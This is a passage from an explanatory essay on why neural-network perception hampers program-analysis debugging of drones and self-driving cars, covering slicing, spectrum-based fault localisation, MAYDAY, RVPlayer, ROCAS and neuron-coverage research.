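# Why Neural-Network Perception Weakens Program Analysis in Debugging Autonomous Systems

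## Program analysis, and what a neural network changes

Program analysis is reasoning about what a program does, from its code (static analysis) or from its runs (dynamic analysis). Debugging is one of its oldest uses. When a program fails, a programmer traces the code and data back from the failure to find the mistake. Programmers have used tools that automate this search on ordinary software for about four decades, and researchers have since applied them to drones. Drones and self-driving cars are cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software senses the physical world and acts on it in a loop. Many of them now rely on neural networks for perception, the step that turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of what is nearby, and the backward search becomes difficult at this step.

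Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, a paper on tracing the causes of driving accidents, write that deep learning models introduce "a significant amount of inherent uncertainty" for traditional program analysis. Their opening example is a Tesla whose Autopilot software recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard and braked hard. They make the claim about uncertainty in their introduction and repeat it almost word for word in their review of earlier tools, but none of their experiments tests it. They compared their own method, which replays an accident with parts of it altered, with only one other, a brute-force search through the settings of every module. They ran no program-analysis tool on a driving system because, they said, no existing technique applied directly to the task. That is reasonable for a paper presenting a new method, but testing the claim requires knowing what the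 older tools need.

### Four ways to trace a failure

In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller describes how an ordinary failure comes about. A programmer leaves a defect in the code. Some input makes the program execute the defect, which puts a wrong value into memory (an "infection"), and the wrong value spreads until it causes a visible failure. Fault localisation is the search back along this chain for the part that must change.

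A toy function called `middle` illustrates the main techniques. It takes three numbers, x, y and z, and should return the middle one. Given 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1 instead of 2. The bug is on line 8, which assigns y to the result when it should assign x.

Program slicing finds line 8 by following dependences between statements. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Mark Weiser noticed more than three decades earlier that programmers debug by working backwards from the wrong output, and that he automated this process. A slicer builds a graph in which each statement depends on the statements that set the values it uses and on the conditions that decide whether it runs. A static slice contains every statement that could affect the wrong value on any input, and it is often very large. A dynamic slice covers only the failing run. In `middle`,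 five assignments could supply the returned value, but the failing run executes only two of them, and the dependence from the return statement leads directly to line 8.

Spectrum-based fault localisation, which Soremekun and colleagues call statistical debugging, does not need such a graph. It records which lines each test executes and counts how many passing and failing tests execute each line. A formula turns these counts into a suspicion score for every line. The usual test suite for `middle` has six tests, one of which fails. Line 8 gets the highest score because the failing test executes it and only one passing test does. In that passing test, x and y are both 3, so the wrong assignment happens to give the right answer.

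Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of numbers. Wherever the code branches, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for taking each. The path to line 8 requires that y be no greater than x and that x be less than z. On that path the function returns y although the middle value is x, so a constraint solver (a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions) only has to find values that make x and y differ, such as 2, 1, 3. `middle` has six paths, but larger programs have vastly more. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains that the number of states to track can grow exponentially with the number of branches. A loop whose condition depends on a symbol may generate branches without end. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still lists constraint solving as the largest bottleneck on big programs. Practical tools cope by using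 ordinary runs, with actual numbers, to guide the search.

Delta debugging looks for the cause of a failure by running the program repeatedly, without examining its code. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) start with an input that makes the program fail and cut it in two. If either half still triggers the failure, the algorithm keeps that half and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces and tries each piece alone, then the whole input minus each piece. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the failure disappear. An early version of the Mozilla browser crashed when printing a certain web page, and the algorithm reduced that page from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. The same procedure works on changes to a program's code. It found the one harmful edit in a 178,000-line update to a debugger in 97 tests,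 which took about four hours. In the worst case, the algorithm can need up to n² + 3n tests for an input of n pieces.

These methods do well on ordinary code. Soremekun and colleagues tried slicing and statistical debugging on 457 bugs in 46 C programs. For programs with a single fault, a programmer who followed the dynamic slice would read 21% of the code on average before reaching the fault, compared with 26% using the best statistical formulas. Reading up to five of the most suspicious lines and then switching to the slice reduced the figure to 15%. However, the programs were small, so 21% of the code was 40 lines.

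### What the tools take for granted

All of this depends on conditions that ordinary software meets so easily that programmers seldom mention them. One is that the failure is repeatable. Zeller writes, "Without determinism, there is no way to prove causality." He defines a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred, so proving that something is a cause takes two runs, one with it and one without. If the program sometimes passes with nothing changed, a pass after removing the suspected cause proves very little.

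*A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (Kang, Choi and Yoo, 2022) lists the assumptions behind an earlier theoretical analysis of spectrum-based localisation: the code is deterministic, it contains a single fault, and at least one test fails. Under these assumptions, a line that some failing test never executed cannot be the fault. Theorists can relax the single-fault assumption, but the mathematics becomes harder.

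The techniques differ in how much they depend on repeated runs. Dynamic slicing needs only a recording of the failing run, and the slice describes that run correctly even if it never recurs. Delta debugging may need hundreds of runs and uses each result to choose the next test, so a single misleading pass can misdirect the rest of the search.

Every technique also needs an oracle, a rule that decides whether an output or a run is correct. A crash is already a clear failure, so detecting it requires no separate rule. For `middle`, the symbolic executor needs the definition of a middle value to check the returned y. Delta debugging requires the least, only an automatic check for one particular failure. A programmer looking for the defect itself must be able to tell sane program states from infected ones all along the chain. Where nobody has written a formal specification, Zeller remarks, "there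 are no errors, only surprises", and someone has to decide whether each surprise is acceptable.

Finally, the tools assume that the cause lies in the code or the input, because they search nowhere else. Slicing and spectrum-based localisation return statements; symbolic execution returns inputs and the path each one takes; delta debugging returns some part of whatever its user has divided up, usually an input or a set of edits. Zeller's chain makes the same assumption, since it traces every failure to a defect that a programmer left in the code.

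### A driving system in modules

An autonomous driving system (ADS) is the software that drives a car, from sensor input to steering and braking. Debugging researchers mostly study systems made of modules, each handling one stage of the work. As Feng and colleagues describe them, sensing gathers raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception interprets the data, picking out traffic signs and tracking objects. Prediction estimates where those objects will move next, planning chooses a route and a short-term path along it, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Other authors divide the work slightly differently. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) includes sensing in perception and adds a separate module for working out where the car is.

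Modules run in parallel and pass each other messages over named channels. When one module publishes a message to a channel, every module that subscribes to the channel receives it. A planning message, for instance, names the lane the car should be in and lists the points it should pass through. Many systems handle this messaging with the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software. Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, used it in its first versions and then moved to a framework that Baidu developed from it. This design helps with debugging because the messages carry timestamps, and an engineer can log and compare them without knowing how any module works inside.

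The networks take up little of the program text in LAV, a research system that won a 2021 contest in the CARLA driving simulator. LAV's central function runs 20 times a second. It reads the sensors, obtains a planned path for the car and predicted paths for other vehicles, and passes an image from the telephoto camera to a network named `brake_model`, which returns a probability that the car should brake. A later line applies the brakes if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.1. So a slice that starts from an unwanted brake command goes back to the threshold comparison, then to the call to `brake_model`, and then into the network.

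The car's actions also change what it sees next. If it brakes late, the next camera image shows the vehicle ahead closer than it would otherwise have been, and every module then works from that image. Shaw and colleagues point out that, under this feedback, modules run hundreds or thousands of times in a single driving scenario. A small error early in the pipeline may surface much later and in another module. Most modules run in every scenario, so a passing drive and a failing one execute largely the same code, and comparing their code coverage does little to tell them apart. A bad drive also doesn't usually stop the program at the point where things went wrong, as a software crash would.

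These obstacles would remain even if programmers had written every module by hand, so deep learning does not explain the whole difficulty. Feng and colleagues do not claim that it does. Besides their remark on uncertainty, they object that an earlier tool for drones depends on specialist knowledge of controller programs, and that the usual graphs of control flow and data dependence cannot handle values that change tens or hundreds of times a second across very different modules. Both objections concern the architecture and are easier to check than the remark about uncertainty.

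### The network as a piece of software

The code for a trained neural network is short and describes a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. Much the same code could sort photographs of flowers or read handwriting. A particular network detects traffic lights because of its weights, often many millions of them. A training procedure, not a programmer, set their values by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction reduced the network's errors on a large collection of examples. A "learned component" is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from weights fitted to data in this way.

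Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. The network is then an ordinary mathematical function, and in principle the same image produces the same output every time. If "inherent uncertainty" meant that networks behave at random, it would be wrong as a general statement. The phrase can, however, mean at least four other things:

- Repeated runs of the same system, with the same code and the same intended input, may come out differently (nondeterminism).
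- Training the same network again, from a different random starting point, gives different weights and so a somewhat different set of mistakes.
- On any given input the network's output is only probably right, and it can be wrong with every part of the software working as built (predictive uncertainty).
- Nobody has written down, in a form that a program could check, which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian or a red light.

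Nondeterminism and retraining affect different tools and call for different remedies. Nondeterminism undermines delta debugging and any comparison of passing with failing runs, but a slice of one recorded run still works. It also occurs in systems without neural networks. Shaw and colleagues trace it to the order and timing of inputs, unintentionally nondeterministic simulators, and operating-system scheduling. Retraining causes problems during repair. Zeller says a programmer proves that something caused a failure by changing it and seeing the failure disappear, and that the changed program should differ from the original as little as possible. A retrained network may differ from the old one in every weight, so if the failure disappears, it is hard to tell which change removed it.

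Predictive uncertainty means that a failure may not trace back to a defect. A network that is right on 99 images in 100 will be wrong on the other one, and that error need not come from a bug in the code. Without a specification, the perception module has no oracle, but the whole car still has one, since a collision is clearly a failure. An engineer may therefore know that a drive went wrong but have no automatic way to tell which of the several thousand perception outputs were also wrong.

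Feng and colleagues do not say which sense they intend, but their text suggests predictive uncertainty. They name the uncertainty of deep learning models as one source of driving errors, separate from the complexity of the physical world and imprecise control software. They attribute differences between runs with an identical set-up to noise in the physical world, not to the networks. On that reading, the claim is plausible and fairly narrow. It concerns components that can fail without containing a defect, and it gives no reason to expect every form of program analysis to stop working on a driving system.

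Published evidence that could settle the question is scarce. Shaw and colleagues searched for all research on debugging driving systems published between January 2015 and February 2025, and got 6,641 results. They screened only the 2,000 that the database ranked as most relevant, which they considered safe because the ten relevant papers they had started from all ranked within the first 1,300. They kept 15 papers. Two of these only analyse records of past bugs and fixes. The other 13, including ROCAS, try to simplify, locate, explain or repair a failure, but seven of them did so only in laboratory conditions, mostly in simulation. More research than this bears on learned components, because the study covered only modular systems and excluded general work on repairing neural networks unless it dealt specifically with driving. Still, Shaw and colleagues found no automated tool that can trace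 a failed drive to the lines of code responsible.

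## How program analysis explains a drone crash

*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes MAYDAY, a tool that traces a drone crash from the flight log to a short stretch of source code containing the bug. The researchers built it for ArduPilot, open-source flight software that runs on many commercial drones. Programmers wrote ArduPilot's controllers by hand, following textbook control theory, and MAYDAY relies on that theory at almost every step.

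The tool looks only for bugs in which the programmer has implemented the control theory incorrectly, for instance by leaving out a check on a value. It ignores broken hardware, falsified sensor signals and general programming errors such as buffer overflows. Such control bugs occur in practice. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) summarises a study of 569 autopilot bugs, in which incorrect parameter limits were one of eight drone-specific types.

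### From flight physics to program variables

A quadrotor can move along three axes and rotate about three, and ArduPilot has a chain of controllers for each of these six motions. Along the x-axis, the position controller compares where the drone should be (the reference, r) with where it is (the state, x). From the error, r − x, it computes a velocity that would bring the drone closer to its target. This velocity becomes the reference for the velocity controller, whose output becomes the reference for the acceleration controller. Since a quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, the accelerations then determine the tilt. The roll angle, for example, is

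φ = atan((−ẍ sin ψ + ÿ cos ψ) / g),

where ẍ and ÿ are the accelerations wanted along the two horizontal axes, ψ is the heading and g is gravity.

Kim and colleagues drew these relations as a graph. Its nodes are the states, references and control parameters, and an arrow means one value depends on another. MAYDAY then connects the graph to the program. ArduPilot's logging functions already read most of these quantities, so they identify the program variable that holds each one. For each arrow, a static backward slice collects all the code through which the first variable could affect the second.

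The slices cover about 40% of ArduPilot's basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branches inside them. MAYDAY adds logging only to those blocks. In flight, the modified program records its path through them and labels each record with the number of the current pass through the control loop. The ordinary flight log includes the same numbers, so an investigator can match the drone's movements to the code that was running at the time.

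### Working back from the crash

MAYDAY starts with the drone's physical behavior. For each controller, it moves a window of a quarter or half a second backwards from the crash and measures the gap between state and reference and the gap between reference and the operator's instructions. It notes the earliest point from which a gap stays too large until the end of the log. The controller with the earliest such point went wrong first, and the others followed because they depend on it. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds for "too large" from fifty test missions.

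MAYDAY then works out which of the controller's inputs caused the failure. Suppose a velocity controller failed first. If the recorded velocity disagrees with the sum of the recorded accelerations over time, the program mishandled its sensor data. If they agree, the likely cause is a control parameter or the controller's own calculation. If the drone followed its reference but the reference departed from the operator's instructions, the program mishandled the mission. Each explanation corresponds to a path through the graph and therefore to particular code. MAYDAY follows the execution log backwards along that path and reports the blocks that ran.

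In the paper's first accident, a quadrotor picks up a package, flies north at 5 metres per second and then turns east. The operator raises a gain, the number that sets how strongly the velocity controllers react to an error, so that the drone can keep its speed with the extra weight. The drone flies north without trouble because at constant speed there is almost no error for the gain to multiply. After the turn, it has to speed up by 5 metres per second along one axis and slow down by the same amount along the other, and it becomes unstable and crashes.

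The flight log showed that the two horizontal velocity controllers deviated first, at about pass 23,267 of the control loop. The acceleration controllers followed their references throughout, which suggested that a parameter was at fault. Tracing backwards, MAYDAY found that a command from the ground had changed the gain at pass 13,938, more than 9,000 passes before the deviation. It reported 34 basic blocks, or 89 lines of source code. Kim and colleagues read those lines and saw that the program accepted the new gain without checking that it was in a safe range.

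They investigated ten accidents in this way. MAYDAY narrowed the code to between 7 and 50 blocks (22 to 137 lines), and the bug was among them every time. A static slice from a corrupted variable, without the physics or the execution log, left between 4,084 and 5,425 blocks to read. Two general bug-finding tools, Cppcheck and Coverity, reported none of the ten bugs.

One of those bugs shows why general tools struggle. A drone that had slowed to 15 centimetres per second for filming would not speed up again. The program was supposed to reject any requested speed below 20, but a programmer had written the wrong variable name, so it checked the current speed instead. It accepted the request for 15, then refused every later request because the current speed was below 20. The line is valid code, and only someone who knows what the check is for can see that it is wrong.

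The logging added little overhead. On a real quadrotor, it lengthened each task by an average of 3.32% of the task's deadline, and half an hour of flight produced at most 1.3 GB of data. Kim and colleagues simulated the accidents for safety and used bugs that were already known. They also did the final reading themselves, so the results do not show how long a developer who didn't know the answer would need.

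Slicing still finds new bugs in handwritten flight code. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) traced operators' commands forwards through ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot, and gave the slices to language models. The models proposed flaws, tested them in a simulator and checked the logs. They found 105 previously unknown flaws, which the researchers confirmed by hand. In a preliminary trial on one PX4 flaw, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three attempts when given a hand-prepared slice, but never when given the full source files.

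### Replaying the flight with changes

MAYDAY has difficulty explaining crashes that are partly caused by weather. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker raises a drone's velocity gain from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone makes deliveries for days without trouble, then crashes when it turns sharply in a strong gust. Every controller exceeds MAYDAY's thresholds within a tenth of a second of the turn, and MAYDAY wrongly identifies the position controller as the source of the crash. Even if it had identified the right controller, several parameter changes would have remained as possible causes.

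Their own tool, RVPlayer, replays the flight in a simulator and changes one thing or another to see whether the drone still crashes. To do this it must reproduce the wind, which most drones have no instrument to measure. It estimates the wind's effect from the equation of motion

ṡ = F(s) + G(s)u + d.

Here s is the drone's state (its position, velocity, angles and rates of rotation), ṡ is how fast the state is changing, and u is the command to the motors. F and G describe how this drone behaves in still air, and Choi and colleagues fit them to data from normal flights. The term d covers everything else, such as wind and drag. Subtracting the predicted change from the measured change gives an estimate of d, which RVPlayer can record and later apply to the simulated drone. It records often only when the drone departs from the prediction. MAYDAY's logs took up 40.5 times as much space as RVPlayer's.

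If the replayed drone crashes as the real one did, RVPlayer can cancel a parameter update, alter the threshold of a safety check or remove the wind. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most promising sets of changes, looks for the smallest set that prevents the crash without altering the earlier part of the flight. This applies Zeller's test for a cause to a physical accident. In the example, removing either the raised gain or the wind prevented the crash, so the crash required both.

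A replay that fails to reproduce the crash suggests that a sensor gave false readings. RVPlayer then checks the sensors in turn, starting with those whose readings it can compare with the known crash site.

Choi and colleagues staged 12 parameter attacks. RVPlayer identified the responsible parameters in all 12, whereas MAYDAY handled six. Each RVPlayer search took 112 to 178 replays and 33 to 141 minutes. To test whether the altered replays were reliable, the researchers also flew a real drone with different combinations of three parameter changes, five times per combination. The replays stayed close to the real flights.

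Only 48 of the 1,194 attacks in the paper's headline figure involved drones or small wheeled robots. The other 1,146 were false GPS signals added to five recorded car journeys, and RVPlayer found the false sensor by comparing the GPS and lidar positions with the car's true position. None of these tests checked whether a car had recognised what was in front of it.

### What both methods depend on

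Both tools need equations that link the quantities in the log. MAYDAY can check a velocity because velocity is accumulated acceleration, and RVPlayer can isolate the wind's effect because it can calculate the motors' effect. No such equation links the pixels of an image to the label "pedestrian". Physics can expose some perception errors, such as a car that jumps ten metres between two frames, but it cannot confirm that a detected car is really there.

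MAYDAY and RVPlayer also need something to compare the log with. MAYDAY has a reference for every controlled state on every pass through the control loop. RVPlayer relies less on references and more on the predicted motion and the true crash site. When a perception network classifies the road as clear, the log contains that output but no correct answer to compare it with.

Choi and colleagues discuss a case in which an attacker jams a drone's camera and the drone hits an obstacle. The obstacle is missing from the drone's record, so RVPlayer cannot reproduce the accident from that record and classifies it as a sensor attack. That is correct here, but RVPlayer would apply the same rule if the camera worked and a neural network missed the obstacle. The investigator would then look for a fault in a working camera.

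The analysis also requires simple surroundings. Wind does not react to a drone's movements, so a single term, d, can represent its whole effect on the drone. Other drivers and pedestrians react to what a car does, so they are harder to model. This difficulty would remain even with a handwritten perception program.

Finally, every step in the code has a purpose that a person can state. In MAYDAY's last stage, a programmer reads some lines of code and notices that a check is missing or tests the wrong thing. RVPlayer attributes a crash either to the weather or to a particular sensor, parameter or safety check, each of which has a known function. A weight in a neural network has no name, and nobody decided what it should do. A perception network lacks the equations, the reference values and the stated purpose, while the number of external actors depends on where the vehicle operates.

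Drones can lose these advantages too. PX4's *Neural Network Control* page lists two experimental modules that fly the drone with a neural network. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one such design, in which a network replaces the whole chain of controllers. An investigator could still compare the drone's position with its target, but would have no intermediate velocity and acceleration references for finding the first failure. Handwritten controllers remain the norm, however. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) describes the classic chained design as the reference architecture for practical flight control.

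### Are the criticisms in ROCAS fair?

Feng and colleagues argue in ROCAS that neither MAYDAY nor RVPlayer suits self-driving cars. They know both tools well, because all three researchers who wrote RVPlayer also worked on ROCAS, and one of them, Xiangyu Zhang, had worked on MAYDAY too.

One objection to MAYDAY is that it identifies only a potentially faulty basic block, not a line of code or a configuration setting. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify the line. But choosing the faulty line from 89 is a modest task for a programmer, and in the package-delivery crash the trace led to the gain and the command that changed it. ROCAS also leaves work for a person. It identifies a parameter, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that someone must then inspect how the program uses that parameter to understand the accident.

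Their objection that MAYDAY depends on specialist knowledge of controllers is stronger. MAYDAY's graph comes from the physics of flight, and nobody has an equivalent graph for recognising traffic lights. They also call its logging heavyweight. The measured overhead was acceptable on a drone, but nobody has measured it on a car, whose software is much larger.

The remark about the uncertainty of deep learning is harder to support from this comparison, although uncertainty may add to the problem. MAYDAY could not trace a crash through a perception network even if the network gave identical results every time and was nearly always right, because it would still have no reference values to compare and no equations to follow.

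Feng and colleagues rightly say that RVPlayer's way of separating out the environment does not carry over to traffic. A red light should change what a car does, but it exerts no force on the car, so it would never appear in d. They kept RVPlayer's idea of replaying an accident with changes, but their changes include moving or removing other vehicles.

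## Why a perception error has no faulty line of code

One of the accidents in ROCAS is a good test of ordinary debugging tools because the program is short and has no obvious bug. The LAV driving system was driving a simulated car through a roundabout when the car braked hard and stopped, although there was no red light. On a real road, the car behind might have hit it. A red truck was ahead, at an angle that gave it some of the visual features of a red traffic light.

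LAV's braking network, `brake_model`, normally returns a probability close to zero when no light is red. With the truck in view, it returned about 0.2. This was above LAV's braking threshold of 0.1, so LAV cut the throttle and braked. Feng and colleagues traced the stop to the truck and the threshold by replaying altered versions of the drive.

It is hard to say which step was wrong. Read as a probability, 0.2 correctly indicates that the car probably should not brake. The comparison with 0.1 worked as written, and a low threshold is reasonable if the car should stop when in doubt. Feng and colleagues call the threshold a misconfiguration because raising it prevents the stop. Their table of results gives 0.2 as the new value, while their worked example uses 0.5. For another LAV accident, in which the car stopped for the wrong traffic light, their search produced a threshold of 0.9. But with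 that setting, the car would drive through any real red light that the network rated at 0.8. Judging whether a threshold is right requires knowing what the network returns for real lights.

### Scoring the lines

A common formula for the suspicion scores in spectrum-based localisation is Ochiai:

score = (failing runs that execute the line) / √(all failing runs × all runs that execute the line)

Suppose an engineer has recorded four drives through the roundabout. In the two failing drives, the red truck is there and the car stops. In the other two, there is no truck and the car drives on. LAV calls the network 20 times a second whatever is on the road, so every line of the network's code runs in all four drives and scores 2/√(2 × 4) = 0.71. The line that applies the brake runs only in the two failing drives, so it scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1, the highest possible score.

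So the line that the formula ranks first did what its programmer intended. The comparison just above it, which contains the threshold, runs on every pass and scores 0.71, the same as the network. The ranking has some use, because an engineer who started from the top-ranked line would soon notice the threshold, but it doesn't help explain why a truck produced 0.2.

The scores also depend on which passing drives the engineer includes. If the engineer adds one in which LAV stops correctly at a real red light, the brake line's score falls to 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82 and the network code's score falls to 2/√(2 × 5) = 0.63. With a hundred such stops, the scores are nearly equal, at 0.140 and 0.139, but the network's code can never score higher than the brake line. Both run in every failing drive, and the score of such a line drops with each passing drive that also executes it. Every passing drive executes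 the network, so its code gets the lowest score such a line can have, however bad the network is.

Most neural networks perform the same sequence of operations on every input, whereas ordinary code branches, so different inputs run different lines. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single randomly chosen input executed all of the code in most of the deep learning systems they tested.

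### One verdict for hundreds of calls

The engineer might do better to judge each call to the network separately. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain why this is difficult. A driving test produces one verdict, pass or fail, for the whole drive. Each module runs at least ten times a second and a test lasts one or two minutes, so that verdict covers 600 to 1,200 runs of every module. LAV calls `brake_model` 600 times in half a minute of driving. If the truck resembled a red light for one second, 20 of those outputs were wrong, but the 580 correct outputs are also labeled "failed".

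Test drives that pass also contain wrong outputs. A network may miss a distant object without harm because it detects the object in a later frame or because object tracking fills the gap. Sometimes no single output is clearly the wrong one. Before an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in 2018, its software kept changing its classification of her. Each change cleared the record of her earlier movement, so the system predicted her path incorrectly. Someone labelling these outputs one by one would have to decide whether the error lay in the unstable classifications or in a prediction method that needed stable ones.

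Even if someone labeled all 600 calls in the red-truck drive, the ranking would stay the same. The network's code would score 20/√(20 × 600) = 0.18, and the brake line would still score 1.

Program analysis does help with handwritten modules. Wan and colleagues used simulation to isolate one failing call to Apollo's planner. They then used Tarantula, a formula similar to Ochiai, to compare the lines executed in that call with those executed in a passing call. This narrowed about 400,000 lines of code to 53 that had run only in the failing call. These included the check on whether the car had enough room to pass an obstacle, which caused the failure.

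### Slicing back into the network

Slicing needs no passing runs, so it avoids the labelling problem. A slice that starts from LAV's brake command soon reaches the last layer of `brake_model`. The value there comes from a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the slice has to include all of that layer's neurons (the units that compute the sums) and the weights attached to them. Each of those neurons depends in the same way on the layer before it, and so on back to the pixels.

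*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives the example of a small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output. Every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so a slice from the output contains all 336 connections. In image networks, a neuron often takes its input from only a small patch of the previous layer, but the network applies the same weights to every patch, so the slice still includes every weight.

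A dynamic slice of `middle` could leave out the assignments that the failing run skipped. A network normally carries out every multiplication on every image, so a dynamic slice can remove little. A slicer could drop the neurons that output zero, since they add nothing to the next layer, but the slice would still be a long list of numbers with no indication of which, if any, is wrong.

*Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) says that almost every neuron affects each output, so it redefines a slice as only the neurons that affect the output most. Its tool, NNSlicer, first records each neuron's average output over the training data. It then runs the image in question and measures how far each neuron's output is from its average. Finally, it works backwards from the network's output, estimates how much each neuron contributed, and keeps the larger contributors.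 Computing a slice for one image took about 550 seconds on ResNet18, a standard image network.

Zhang and colleagues found the slices useful for detecting manipulated images, shrinking networks and choosing which parts to protect from theft, but did not test them for finding the cause of a wrong output. A ranked slice also lacks an ordinary slice's guarantee that nothing outside it could have affected the value. Its size is a setting, and *NeuSemSlice* (2024) compares slicing methods that keep the top 10% of neurons, the top 20% and so on.

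Every kind of slice ends at the weights, which are constants in a file. When a slice of handwritten code ends at a constant such as 0.1, somebody chose that number and may remember why. A training procedure computed the weights, so to explain them an engineer has to examine the training images and the training code, which may contain a bug.

The slice would be just as large even if `brake_model` returned exactly 0.2 for the same image every time, so uncertainty is not the obstacle here.

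### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues tried to make coverage more meaningful by measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. The single input that executed all of the code covered fewer than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues reasoned that tests that leave most neurons inactive also leave most of the network's learned rules untested, much as a weak test suite leaves branches of a program unexecuted.

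Their tool, DeepXplore, both measures tests and generates them. It takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image step by step to activate more neurons and make one network disagree with the rest. The disagreement replaces an oracle, because if one steering network turns left and another turns right, at least one is probably wrong. The tool found thousands of such cases in 15 networks. One network, built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, correctly steered left for one image but steered right, into a guard rail, for a slightly darker copy.

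Researchers soon questioned whether coverage had much to do with this success. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows a toy network of six neurons whose coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. A measure that approaches its maximum so quickly can hardly separate a good test set from a poor one. High coverage was probably incidental to the errors that earlier tools found. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the tools found these errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, meaning inputs with small changes calculated to alter the network's output.

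Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage measures the quality of a test suite. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial images and added a term that rewards activity in more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images, for eight networks, including two steering networks of the DAVE-2 type. If coverage measured quality, suites with higher coverage should have fooled the networks more often. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less realistic images. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) found in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that coverage-guided generation did worse than ordinary adversarial attacks, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage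 Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

In these experiments, only successful adversarial attacks counted as defects, which limits what the results show. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that most research on coverage has the same limitation, although networks also get unaltered images wrong. They add that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults even in ordinary software, where a single test that triggers a bug may cover very little code. The experiments are therefore good evidence that raising coverage is a poor way to fool a network, but weaker evidence about mistakes like the one over the red truck, where nobody was trying to fool the network.

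Kim, Humbatova and colleagues mainly criticise Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure that drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread. For one neuron, this is the variance. Two inputs that give +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so extra tests have lowered the coverage. To avoid this, Neural Coverage ignores any input that would reduce the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same set of photographs 20 times, the lowest result for one network was 10.42% below the highest. They still want a coverage measure, preferably one that counts distinct targets, because such a count cannot fall and testers can use it to decide when to stop.

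In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested several coverage measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures tracked the variety of a test set much better, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations under one definition of variety and 30 under another. Language models differ considerably from perception networks, but the result fits the earlier ones. Coverage may show a tester that a test set lacks variety, but there is little evidence that it helps find faults. Coverage alone also cannot locate a fault, because an active neuron may be working correctly or incorrectly. Some methods for repairing networks do score individual neurons by their activity when the network is right and when it is wrong.

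### The missing specification

The specification for `middle` fits in a sentence. The one for `brake_model` could be "return a high probability if a red light applies to this car". A person understands this immediately, but a program cannot check it because its input is only numbers. One frame of the driving footage that Harel-Canada and colleagues used is 480 by 640 pixels in three colours, or 921,600 values, and somebody would have to specify which combinations of those values contain a red light.

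A rule for recognizing a red traffic light might require a red patch of a certain size at a certain height, but a red truck could also match. A stricter rule would miss real lights that are half hidden by branches or washed out by low sun. The billboard that a Tesla braked for is harder still to exclude, because it did show a stop sign. Braking was wrong because the sign was part of an advertisement. Pedestrians vary even more than traffic lights, since they crouch, carry umbrellas, push bicycles and step out from behind vans.

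People recognise pedestrians easily but can't state the rule they use, so developers train a network on labelled examples. The labels give the right answer only for those images. Pei and colleagues note that developers influence the learned rules only indirectly, through the training data and the design of the network, and mostly do not know what the rules are. Unless the training code had a bug, no programmer's mistake led to the red-truck output, so it does not fit Zeller's account, which traces every failure to such a mistake.

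People can still judge a network's output. Anyone who looks at the image of the truck can see that it contains no red light. A simulator also holds the position of every vehicle and the colour of every light, so it can supply correct answers automatically, though only for simulated drives. A correct answer for one frame is an oracle for that frame, but it does not show which weights should have been different.

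### Relations between outputs

Partial specifications can reach images that nobody has labelled. A metamorphic relation states how a program's output should respond when its input changes in a known way. Let f(x) be the steering angle that a network computes for image x, and let T(x) be the same scene in the rain. A tester can require that

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε,

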